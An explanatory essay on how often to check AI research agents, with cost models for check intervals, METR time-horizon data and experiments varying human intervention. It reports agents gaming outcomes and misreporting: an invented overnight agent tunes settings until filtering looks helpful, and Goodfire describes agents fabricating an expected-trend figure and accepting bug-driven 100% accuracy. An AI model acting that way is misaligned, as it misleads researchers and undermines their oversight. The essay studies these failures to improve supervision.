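# How often to check on AI research agents: close steering versus long unattended runs

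## What it means to steer an agent closely or leave it to run

A research agent is an AI model that does research by using tools in a loop. The model reads an instruction, writes some code, runs it, reads the output and picks the next step, repeating this until it stops or something stops it. Its tools include a command line, a code editor, web search and GPUs (the chips used to train neural networks). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use such agents all day, often in several sessions at once. OpenAI also reports that it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

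A researcher can steer an agent closely, redirecting it every few minutes, or leave it to run overnight and read the result the next day. Close steering takes up the researcher's attention, but an agent left alone may spend the night working on the wrong thing.

### One project, done both ways

In a small invented project, a researcher has a large file of product reviews, each labeled positive or negative, and a small model that learns to predict the label. Many of the reviews are near-copies of one another, and the researcher wants to know whether removing the near-copies from the training data makes the model do better on new reviews. The plan is to train the model five times on the full data and five times on each of three filtered versions, because single results vary by chance. At twenty minutes each on one GPU, the twenty training jobs take six hours and forty minutes.

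In the afternoon, the researcher sits at the desk and follows the agent's work. The agent loads the data and prints a count by month. Seeing March in the list, the researcher remembers a colleague mentioning that the March labels are reversed, which nobody ever wrote down. The agent drops March, writes the filter, and runs two short trial jobs. The log shows that the model trained on filtered data took fewer steps, because the agent had set three passes through the data and the filtered data is smaller. A lower score could then come from less training and have nothing to do with duplicates, so the researcher asks for equal steps. All this takes an hour, and the researcher does no other work during it.

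Each stretch of agent work between two human inputs is a *turn*, and a turn can last seconds or hours. The *run* is everything from the instruction to the final result, however many turns it holds. *Close steering* means working in short turns, with a person reading and redirecting throughout. Whenever the researcher inspected the work and could have corrected it, that was a *check*. Both checks here were also *interventions*, because the researcher changed what the agent did. (Some studies count a formal approval as an intervention too.)

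Now suppose the researcher starts the same project at seven in the evening. She writes the agent a paragraph, remembers to mention March, gives it the GPU until seven in the morning, and goes home. This is an *unattended run*, in which no person looks at the work until the agent stops. Setup takes twenty minutes. The five full-data jobs finish at nine and the fifteen filtered ones at two. All fifteen filtered models were trained for too few steps, and they score a point worse than the full-data models. The agent spends the remaining five hours adjusting the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) for the filtered models only, and by seven it has found a setting that puts them half a point ahead. The morning report concludes that filtering helps, but only the five full-data jobs, out of thirty-five in total, are usable.

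Two different things went wrong. The step count was a plain mistake that spoiled the work after it. An agent's *error rate* is the number of such mistakes it makes per hour of work. The hunt for a learning rate was *drift from intent*, a growing gap between the agent's goal and the researcher's. The researcher wanted to know whether filtering helps, but by three in the morning the agent was looking for a way to make it help, possibly without a single error in its code.

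The overnight run could also have gone well. If the agent had kept the steps equal and stopped after job twenty, the researcher would have had the answer at breakfast after five minutes of typing. The afternoon researcher spent an hour and still has to wait nearly seven hours for training to finish.

### How often, at which points, and who starts it

Arguments about "more" or "less" oversight often conflate three choices. One is how often to check. Another is when in the work to check, which can matter more. If the researcher makes two evenly spaced checks overnight, at eleven and three, six filtered jobs will already have run with the wrong step count by the first check, wasting two hours. A single check at 9:20, when the first filtered job ends, would limit the waste to twenty minutes. A single check of the settings at 7:20, before any job starts, would prevent it.

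A person can check on the agent on a schedule of their own, or the agent can stop and ask. Leaving it to the agent takes none of the person's time while all goes well, but it only works if the agent notices that something needs asking. The disappointing result at two in the morning might have prompted a question, but nothing in the step count would have. A *gate* doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. It is a point in the workflow, chosen in advance by the researcher, where the agent must wait for a person's decision whether or not anything looks wrong, for instance before the first full-length job.

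### Steering in a live notebook

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes what close steering looks like in daily work. It is a first-hand account from a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, control of a Jupyter notebook, which is a document made of small blocks of code, or cells, that run one at a time. Each cell's output appears underneath it, and a background process keeps everything in memory.

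Notebooks make short turns practical because they keep a loaded model in memory. An agent that writes whole scripts can spend minutes loading a large model, hit a trivial error on the next line, and have to load the model again. In a notebook, it can fix one cell and rerun only that. The researcher and agent can therefore talk over a plan, run a few cells, look at the plot, and try something else. The notebook also makes the work easier to check, because code, figures and notes sit in one file with a timestamp and a descriptive name, whereas agents working in scripts left many near-identical files.

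Goodfire argues that a person needs to watch the agent because research, unlike software, mostly comes without tests. An agent can't run a test suite to find out when to accept a negative result or when a result is too good to be true, and in Goodfire's experience agents err towards optimism. One agent couldn't get the real data, so it made a figure of the trend it expected to see. Agents also called a mediocre score "meaningful signal" and accepted 100% accuracy that was caused by a bug. A person who knows the subject can spot such problems at a glance. These are anecdotes, without counts, from the period of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Goodfire expected many of the habits to fade as models improved.

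Its other argument should hold up better as agents improve. Much of the knowledge a research project depends on never gets into its files: a discussion in a chat thread, an idea someone tried long ago and dropped, a hunch built up over weeks of conversation. A more capable agent could search the chat logs or ask, but researchers often don't know that a fact matters until they see a mistake on the screen, as with the March labels. Close steering lets them supply the fact early, before other work depends on the misunderstanding.

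Schwarz (2025), in *Deep Vs. Interactive Research*, argued similarly about agents that search the web and write reports. Because small early errors cascade, he expected people who guide the work in small steps to get more accurate results, as long as they are better than AI at spotting errors and choosing the next question. He drew on a benchmark built by his own team, which ranked automated tools against one another but not against people steering them. Early errors do cascade, but the benchmark didn't test whether steering gives more accurate results, so his claim remains an argument about the tools of mid-2025.

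Goodfire used close steering but later also built a version of its agent that runs experiments without supervision, so that several could try different approaches to one question at the same time. This is common just after a first experiment succeeds, when a batch of follow-ups can run in parallel. Unread results pile up, but Goodfire considers this fairly harmless because an unreviewed experiment doesn't block the next one, whereas an application full of unread code soon reaches the point where only agents can work on it.

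### Dispatch: a goal, a budget and a stopping rule

To *dispatch* an agent is to give it a written goal, a budget and a stopping rule, and then leave it to run. The goal has to include a way to tell success from failure. The budget limits the hours, money or computing the agent can use. The stopping rule sets when it must end and report, even if budget remains. The overnight project lacked a good stopping rule. "Stop after twenty jobs, whatever the results" would have prevented the search for a learning rate, though not the error in the step count.

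*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper on using AI to do research on computer systems, describes something close to pure dispatch. Its case studies mostly use OpenEvolve, a program in which language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the next round builds on the better ones. The researchers write down the problem, the evaluation criteria and the necessary context, then start OpenEvolve. In one case, the task was to reorder a database table so that a language model reading it could reuse more of its earlier computation. A hundred rounds took about an hour and cost less than $7. The resulting code did about as well as the best published method and ran three times as fast. The autoresearch loop, in which an agent keeps editing a training script and retesting it, follows the same pattern.

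Leaving an agent to run saves the researcher's time. The agent can work through the night on hardware that would otherwise sit idle, and one person can have several running at once. The same paper suggests that long runs also help because some good ideas look bad halfway through. In the table-reordering search, the version at round 32 was faster but grouped the data less accurately. Round 72 recovered accuracy, and the final program came at round 97. Another search looked for a way to spread the parts of a large model evenly over many GPUs. The layout that eventually gave a fivefold speedup brought no gain at first, and sometimes made the balance worse. A supervisor checking every ten rounds might well have stopped work on it.

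Human hints had mixed effects in these searches. In a scheduling problem, hints about batching led the search towards poor designs, and the search without them found a policy 30% faster. In the GPU problem, the researchers thought hints would have prevented many wasted rounds. In general, they found human feedback most useful when a search kept repeating itself without making progress.

These results all come from problems where a computer can score every attempt quickly, cheaply and reliably, and *Barbarians at the Gate* recommends the method only for such problems. This limits what the results can show about leaving agents alone, because an evaluator scored every version even though no person was checking. Goodfire's experiments and the project with the reviews had no such evaluator. The paper also lists two open questions: how best to balance interactive assistants and autonomous systems,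 and when human guidance adds value.

### Why a time horizon is not a checking interval

One published number looks as if it might settle the question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures *time horizons*, a metric that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Agents attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success *p* against the human time *t*, which amounts to

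$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where *H* is the horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t = H* the chance is one half.

In the latest figures, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. It found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those figures could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that factor applies to the newest figure, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62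 hours.

The 27 hours are how long the work would take a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so METR treats the horizon as a measure of difficulty, not of how long an agent can act on its own. A 27-hour task might take an agent an afternoon. Conversely, the overnight run above lasted twelve hours, nearly all of it spent waiting for the GPU, and the work in it would have taken a skilled person perhaps an hour or two.

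The horizon is the task length at which half of an agent's attempts fail, so it isn't a safe period to leave the agent unchecked. It also doesn't show when an attempt goes wrong, which may be in the first ten minutes. Shorter tasks fail less often, but with *β* = 1, a round value for illustration, a 27-hour horizon still implies that one in ten three-hour tasks goes wrong. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A researcher with a new task doesn't know which of these groups it belongs to.

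Real research is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, about half what the illustrative curve would give. The rate was 79% for checking on training runs but about a quarter for complex coding of the software that runs trained models. Models are weaker still at work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

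In a note on its limits, METR (2026) adds that none of the tasks used for the measure at that point involved interaction with a person, so it could not show what steering contributes. METR also warns against assuming that an agent with twice the horizon needs half the supervision. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more of the researcher's time.

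## A simple model of the best interval between checks

Doubling an agent's horizon would reduce the supervision it needs by less than half, even if its failures got no harder to sort out. A short calculation shows why and gives a rough estimate of how long to leave an agent alone.

Suppose a researcher checks the work every *T* hours. Each check uses up the equivalent of *c* hours of agent work, counting the researcher's time and any disruption. The agent makes serious errors at random, at a rate of λ per hour. Everything it does after such an error is worthless until the next check, when the researcher spots the error and sends the agent back to the point where it went wrong.

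Checking costs *c* every *T* hours, or *c*/*T* per hour. An error falls on average halfway between two checks and so spoils *T*/2 hours of work. At λ errors an hour, that adds λ*T*/2. The total loss per hour of work is about

$$L(T)=\frac{c}{T}+\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

Frequent checks inflate the *c*/*T* term and rare checks inflate the other. The slope of the curve, −*c*/*T*² + λ/2, reaches zero at

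$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}},\qquad L(T^*)=\sqrt{2c\lambda}$$

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the researcher spends as much time checking as she loses to mistakes she hasn't found yet. She can therefore test her interval without estimating λ. If she spends an hour a day checking an agent and loses only ten minutes a day to errors caught late, she is checking too often.

The loss curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. Checking at *r* times the best interval multiplies the loss by (*r* + 1/*r*)/2, so an interval twice or half the best one increases the loss by only 25%. A rough guess at λ is therefore good enough. If the guess is wrong by a factor of five, the interval is wrong by a factor of only about 2.2, and the loss is about a third above the minimum. But if the interval itself is five times too long or too short, the loss is 2.6 times the minimum.

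### The same problem on unreliable computers

A long computation on an unreliable machine can crash and lose all its work, so operators save its state from time to time. Each save takes machine time, but a crash then loses only the work done since the last save. In a 1974 note, *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, Young derived the best interval as √(2*T*ₛ*T*_f), where *T*ₛ is the time a save takes and *T*_f is the average time between failures. This is the formula above, with *T*ₛ for *c* and *T*_f for 1/λ. In Young's example, an IBM mainframe took 15 seconds to save and failed about once in 15 hours of running, which gives a best interval of 21 minutes.

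Three decades later, in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, Daly (2006) added up the time a job spends computing, saving, redoing work and restarting. For small *c* he got Young's result again, plus correction terms for machines that fail often. In his simulations with five-minute saves, Young's formula worked well when failures came a day apart and broke down completely when they came every 15 minutes. So Young's formula is reliable only while the best interval is short compared with the time between errors.

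Young assumed that the operator notices a crash at once, so the lost work is what the computer did between the last checkpoint and the crash. An agent, however, usually carries on after a mistake, so the lost work is what it does between the mistake and the next check. The average loss is half an interval in both cases, so the same formula applies.

The loss term λ*T*/2 assumes that the researcher can find the moment of the error and keep the good work before it. Often she can't, and has to redo everything since the last check. The loss term is then λ*T*, and the best interval shrinks by a factor of √2, to √(*c*/λ). In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a version of this rule for language-model agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps, getting about 5% of steps wrong, while a program checked the result every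 few steps and sent the model back to the last good point if it found an error. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The intervals with the lowest total were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had forecast, so the best interval doubled each time the count for a check quadrupled. They also forecast the totals well. For one setting they predicted the equivalent of 24.4 calls and measured 24.2.

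That is the cleanest confirmation of the square-root rule for an AI agent, but research work lacks the two advantages it relied on, a program that never missed an error and problems with right answers.

### From time horizon to interval

To use the formula, a researcher needs a value for λ. If the error rate is constant, the chance of getting through *t* hours of work without a spoiling error is e^(−λ*t*). The time horizon *H* is the length at which this chance is one half, so

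$$\lambda=\frac{\ln 2}{H}\approx\frac{0.69}{H},\qquad T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2cH}{\ln 2}}$$

Suppose a check takes five minutes and the agent works at human pace. With a horizon of one hour, λ is 0.69 per hour, the best interval is about 29 minutes, and the loss is about 34%. With a horizon of 27 hours, METR's highest recent figure for public models, the best interval is about 2.5 hours and the loss is 6.5%. These approximations are a little rough for the one-hour agent, for which an exact calculation under the same assumptions gives an interval of 28 minutes, with 28% of all time lost, checks included. For the 27-hour agent, the exact and approximate figures are nearly the same.

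At a fixed *c*, the best interval grows with the square root of the horizon, so a horizon 27 times as long allows an interval only about five times as long. Doubling the horizon removes just 29% of the checks. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would quadruple, and the best interval would double, about every seven months. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the horizon. If a horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, as METR's may be, the interval is wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the researcher loses only about 9% more than she would with the best interval.

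Horizons are measured in human working time, so an agent that works *s* times as fast as a person makes errors *s* times as often by the clock. The simplest conversion is to calculate the interval in hours of human work and then divide it by *s*. At ten times human speed, the 2.5-hour interval becomes 15 minutes.

| Time horizon | Best interval, in human working time | Loss | The same interval by the clock, at ten times human speed |
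|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 29 minutes | 34% | 3 minutes |
| 4 hours | 59 minutes | 17% | 6 minutes |
| 27 hours | 2.5 hours | 6.5% | 15 minutes |
| 108 hours | 5.1 hours | 3.3% | 31 minutes |

This conversion treats five minutes of the researcher's time as equal to five minutes of human-pace work, which makes sense if the agent keeps working while she reads. If the agent has to wait, each check delays fifty minutes' worth of human-pace work. Setting *c* to fifty minutes gives an interval of 48 minutes of clock time and a loss of about 21%.

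The agent in the overnight product-review run was slow by this measure because it mostly waited for the GPU. It would make few errors per hour, but nearly all of them would come in the few minutes when it was writing code or picking settings, so a constant error rate is a poor model of that run.

### What a check costs and what it catches

Each check takes a fixed *c* hours plus reading time that grows with the amount of work to read. If reading takes *a* hours for each hour of output, checking takes (*c* + *aT*)/*T*, or *c*/*T* + *a*, hours per hour of output. Because *a* is the same at every interval, it doesn't affect the best one. But reading still takes time, and ten minutes of it per hour of output adds a loss of 17% whether the researcher reads hourly or daily.

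The only reason to wait between checks is the fixed part of the effort, such as breaking off other work, remembering what the agent was doing and opening the right files. Without it, the best interval would shrink to nothing, and Zhao and colleagues show that in their setting it is best to check after every step if the effort of checking is strictly proportional to the output. If catching up becomes quicker, for instance because of a good summary at the top of the log, the best interval gets shorter, since the same attention then covers more checks. The size of each part in practice has to be measured.

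The time spent on each error, such as explaining the mistake to the agent, also doesn't change the best interval, as long as it doesn't depend on how late the researcher finds the error. Daly found this for the time a computer takes to restart. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, found the same for errors that surface only after a delay, correcting an earlier paper that had included the delay in the formula.

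The time needed to track down an error, however, grows with the interval, because there is more work to search. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel or filling in a spreadsheet from invoices. When they saw a wrong result, they typically went back to the beginning and stepped through everything until they found the mistake. If searching takes *d* hours per hour of work searched, the loss term grows to λ(1 + *d*)*T*/2, and the best interval gets shorter.

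People also miss things. Suppose each check catches an existing error with probability *q*. An error costs half an interval before the first check that could catch it, and then a full interval for every check that misses it. On average it takes 1/*q* checks to catch it, so the loss term becomes

$$\lambda T\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

At *q* = 1 this equals λ*T*/2, as before. At *q* = 0.5 it is three times as large, which cuts the best interval to about 58% of its former length and raises the loss by 73%. For the 27-hour agent, the best interval is then an hour and a half and the loss is 11%.

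A reviewer who misses more errors should check more often, because each check is another chance to catch the error. This depends on the checks being independent, and with one person they frequently aren't. A researcher who overlooked the wrong step count at nine o'clock because she never thinks about step counts will overlook it again at ten. Extra checks are wasted on errors of that kind, and a second reviewer or a different sort of test would help more.

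The best interval also gets shorter as the agent's time gets more expensive, even if the agent is no more likely to go wrong, because *c* is measured in agent-hours. Suppose a check takes five minutes of a researcher's time, worth $8. If an hour of the agent's work is worth $100, *c* is about five minutes. If the agent is running experiments on a large cluster at $400 an hour, *c* falls to little more than a minute and the best interval halves. At $25 an hour, *c* rises to about twenty minutes and the interval doubles.

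This weakens the effect of longer horizons. Better agents make fewer errors, which lengthens the best interval, but an hour of their work is also worth more, which shortens it. If an agent's horizon and the value of an hour of its work both double, *T*\* doesn't change.

### Is the error rate constant?

The step from horizon to error rate assumed that an agent is as likely to fail in its tenth hour as in its first. Ord (2025) proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He fitted the data behind METR's original time-horizon estimates with a curve that has a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. His curve fitted about as well as METR's own and used one fewer parameter. On this view an agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's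 work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of smaller ones that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a failure in any of them. Under his model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, and he thought the difference was within the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the published version of METR's original paper, puts the 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons across its models, which means that agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

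In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, under which the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp(−(*t*/*b*)^*k*), where *b* sets the scale. The error rate is constant if *k* = 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted values of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to about 0.37 for humans. At a constant rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 6% chance of going wrong in its first two and a half hours. With *k* = 0.6 the chance is 15%. If the curve described what happens during a run, the first check should therefore come sooner, and later ones could be further apart.

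But METR's curve compares different tasks rather than following any one task from beginning to end. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, each with its own constant error rate. The agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short, and nearly all of them when they are long. Its successes on long tasks are therefore almost all on easy ones, and the combined curve flattens as if the agent's error rate fell during a task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. Curves like METR's, when they fall gently enough, fit a constant, falling or rising error rate within each task equally well.

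Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate these. If the error rate within each task is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at a two-hour task is to succeed, because both involve two hours of work at the same error rate. If errors become more likely as a task goes on, the two short attempts are more likely to both succeed than the long one is to succeed. Ruiqi Zhao made this comparison using METR's published runs and found no model for which the data clearly pointed to a falling rate. For all five of the most capable models in the older data release, the data pointed to a rising rate.

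That second finding is shaky. In the newer release, it disappears when the analysis keeps only tasks that METR timed with real people. It also depends on attempts being independent and on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length. A rising rate could also just mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Settling the question would require stopping agents at several points in the same task and counting how many had already gone wrong.

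The mixture of easy and hard tasks is probably the most useful part of this for a researcher deciding when to check. Ruiqi Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts ended all in success or all in failure, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Much of the risk therefore depends on which task the agent has been given. An early check that finds no problems is evidence that the agent can do this task, which justifies a longer interval before the next check, even if the agent isn't getting more reliable as it works. If the agent can't do the task, sending it back to try again will mostly produce the same failure, so the check helps only if the researcher supplies what was missing or stops the run.

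A constant error rate can be a good working assumption even when it isn't quite true. In the arithmetic test on GPT-6 Astra, error rates differed sharply between steps, but the forecasts were still accurate. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if the rate varies between two limits, the expected cost stays between the costs at those limits.

### Errors that cluster at a few decisions

The formula works badly when nearly all the risk is concentrated in one part of the run. For example, a twelve-hour run might have a 30% chance that the agent gets the settings wrong at the start, and almost no risk after that. The average rate is 0.025 errors per hour, for which the formula gives an interval of about 2.6 hours. Five checks spaced 2.4 hours apart, the last of them at the end, take 25 minutes. With that schedule, a bad start goes unnoticed for 2.4 hours, an average loss of 43 minutes per run.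 One check straight after the agent chooses the settings and another at the end take ten minutes in total, and the first catches the error before it wastes any time.

For a single risky decision there is a simpler rule. A check straight afterwards is worth making if

$$p\,q\,R>c$$

where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *q* the chance that the researcher would notice, and *R* the number of hours that would otherwise go to waste. Before a twelve-hour job, a five-minute check by someone who always notices pays for itself even if the chance of a mistake is only 1%, because 1% of twelve hours is about seven minutes. If she notices only half the time, it doesn't. This is the case for a gate before an expensive job, and it holds for quite reliable agents.

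Most runs fall somewhere between having one risky decision and having errors at a steady rate. Zhou and colleagues built a scheduling program for these runs, in which each step has its own success rate. The program works backwards from the end of the task, comparing the expected time for each possible position of the next check. In their five-step example, it places a check after each of the early steps, where the agent is least reliable, and none between the last two.

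They then tried the program on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. With checks during the task, people finished 13.5% sooner than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the earlier checks. The researchers had set the agents' accuracy beforehand, so they could give the program good numbers, but someone with a new task would have to guess them.

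Errors also cluster in time. Young remarked that computer failures tend to come in bunches, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. The same happens when a researcher corrects an agent and it misunderstands the correction, so the first interval after an intervention should be short, whatever the average error rate.

### Agents that correct themselves

In the model, the agent doesn't notice its mistakes and continues until someone stops it. Many real agents notice mistakes and repair them. METR's staff read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, and found that o1 was much better at adapting after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed.

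Good self-correction can make scheduled checks pointless. An agent might make 0.69 mistakes per hour, as in the one-hour-horizon example, but always find and fix each one, on average after ten minutes. Without any checks, it would lose about 7 minutes of every hour, or about 12%. The earlier agent lost 34% even with checks at the best possible times.

A time horizon already accounts for self-correction, because a mistake that the agent fixes before the task ends doesn't count as a failure. A researcher who sets λ to ln 2/*H* shouldn't reduce it again for the agent's ability to recover. Agents can easily fix mistakes that produce an error message, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be ones that look like normal results, such as comparing models trained for unequal numbers of steps. A person may find these hard to see too. A better agent could therefore lower λ and *q* together, which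 would cancel some of the gain in the interval.

### Harm that no check can undo

In the model, an error only wastes time. But an agent may also delete the only copy of a dataset, send an email or spend the month's computing budget. If the damage is immediate, checking an hour later prevents no more of it than checking a day later. The expected harm is the same at every interval, so it drops out of the formula for *T*\*, even when it is far larger than everything else in the calculation.

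The right response is therefore to require a check before the action or make the action impossible, rather than to shorten the interval. The rule for a single decision still applies, but *R* is now all the time lost to the damage. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent will destroy data that took 200 hours to collect, the expected loss is twelve minutes, which is more than the five minutes the check takes.

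Backups can turn permanent damage into lost time, as long as someone notices the damage before the last good copy is overwritten. Aupy and colleagues analysed a computer that keeps only a fixed number of saved states. If an error stays hidden for too long, every saved state contains it, and the job has to start again from nothing. Saving more often makes this more likely, because the same number of copies then covers a shorter period. They propose verifying the work just before saving it, so that at least one saved copy is always good. For a research agent, that would mean keeping the last version a person approved, however many automatic saves come after it.

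### Neglecting a robot and interrupting a person

People who work with robots faced this question before language-model agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines a robot's *neglect tolerance* using a curve that shows how its effectiveness declines after the operator stops paying attention. The operator can ignore the robot for as long as its effectiveness stays above some acceptable level.

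Such a curve describes drift from intent better than a model of sudden errors does. If the share of an agent's effort going to the wrong thing rises steadily by *g* per hour after each check, the average share over an interval of *T* hours is *gT*/2. This has the same form as the loss from errors, so we can add *g* to λ. A time horizon doesn't measure *g*, because METR's tasks have clear criteria for success. Where the goal is vague, an interval based on the horizon alone will be too long.

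Olsen and Goodrich also calculated the share of an operator's attention that each robot takes. If an interaction takes time *IE* and the robot can then manage alone for time *NT*, the share is *IE*/(*IE* + *NT*). The inverse, (*IE* + *NT*)/*IE*, is the *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can run. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later used measured fan-out to calculate the effort each interaction takes. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect tolerance to judge what an operator could do with the time left over.

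A researcher who spent five minutes checking each agent every 29 minutes could run about seven agents working at human speed. With checks every two and a half hours, she could run about thirty. If the agents worked at ten times human speed and needed checking every 15 minutes, she could run only four. These numbers are upper limits. Olsen and Goodrich point out that each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. With agents, this would raise *c* and so lengthen the best interval, even though more could go wrong with more agents running.

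They also describe a robot that speeds towards its target and into a dead end. It is doing well by any momentary measure. An agent that tunes one setting all night can look equally busy, so whoever checks on it has to judge where the work is heading as well as whether it is moving.

Eric Horvitz, at Microsoft, came at the problem from the side of the person being interrupted. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, had the program estimate the probability that the user wanted help, and step in only if the expected benefit was greater than that of doing nothing. If help is worth *B* when the user wants it and costs *C* when she doesn't, the program should act once the probability exceeds

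$$p^*=\frac{C}{B+C}$$

At middling probabilities, LookOut could ask the user first.

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, applied the same reasoning to notifications. A message is worth an alert only if learning about it later would harm the user more than being disturbed now. That depends on how long it would be before she looked anyway, which they call the inspection interval.

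For a research agent that can stop and ask, the same rule applies as for a risky decision, with *R* as the time until the next scheduled check. If asking takes five minutes and the researcher will be back in two and a half hours and would spot any mistake, the agent should ask whenever it thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that it has gone wrong. The threshold rises to 17% if she is due in half an hour, and falls to 0.7% if the next check is twelve hours away. An agent on an overnight run should therefore be much readier to ask than one with a person nearby, but this only works if someone is there to answer and the agent can tell a 1% chance of being wrong from a 10% chance.

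## Experiments that vary how much a person steps in

If an agent's errors cluster at a few decisions, a few well-placed checks should help more than many evenly spaced ones. An experimenter could test this directly by giving one agent the same projects several times and varying only the points at which a person steps in. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest such experiment so far in *AutoResearchClaw*.

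Earlier work had favoured more involvement. In 2025 Schmidgall and colleagues built Agent Laboratory, a research system that could work alone or with a person as co-pilot, and users could decide how often to give feedback. According to Liu and colleagues, its papers improved when a person took part at every stage. But comparing involvement at every stage with none can't show whether fewer checks would have worked as well.

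### Seven modes, ten topics

AutoResearchClaw uses language-model agents to turn a research idea into a finished paper in 23 fixed stages. In the early stages, the agents search the literature, form hypotheses and design an experiment. They then write the code, run it, repair it if it crashes and analyse the results. In the last stages, they draft, review and revise the paper and check its citations. At two stages, three agents with different roles argue about the hypotheses or the results before the program moves on.

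The ten topics were small machine-learning comparisons, such as which way of rescaling data suits a simple classifier, or how best to tune a random forest. Each experiment was meant to finish in under ten minutes on a single processor core. Liu and colleagues ran every topic once in each of seven modes:

- *Full-Auto* is an unattended run.
- *Gate-Only* has three gates, at the screening of the literature, the design of the experiment and the final quality review.
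- *CoPilot* has guidance at those three points and at three more: the hypotheses, the analysis of results and the draft of the paper. The program can also pause when it is unsure.
- *Thorough* has guidance at eight boundaries between phases.
- *Step-by-Step* requires approval at all 23 stages.
- *Pre-Experiment* keeps only CoPilot's first three points.
- *Post-Experiment* keeps only CoPilot's last three.

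An automated judge scored each paper from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as acceptance. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that never produced a valid paper from mean quality and the acceptance rate. The last column below includes those runs by counting accepted papers out of all ten topics.

| Mode | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, of valid papers | Accepted, of ten topics |
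|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
| CoPilot | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |

More human involvement didn't reliably produce better papers. CoPilot, which had six interventions, did best, while Thorough had eight and got fewer than half as many papers accepted. Requiring approval at three gates led to as many acceptances as requiring it at every stage.

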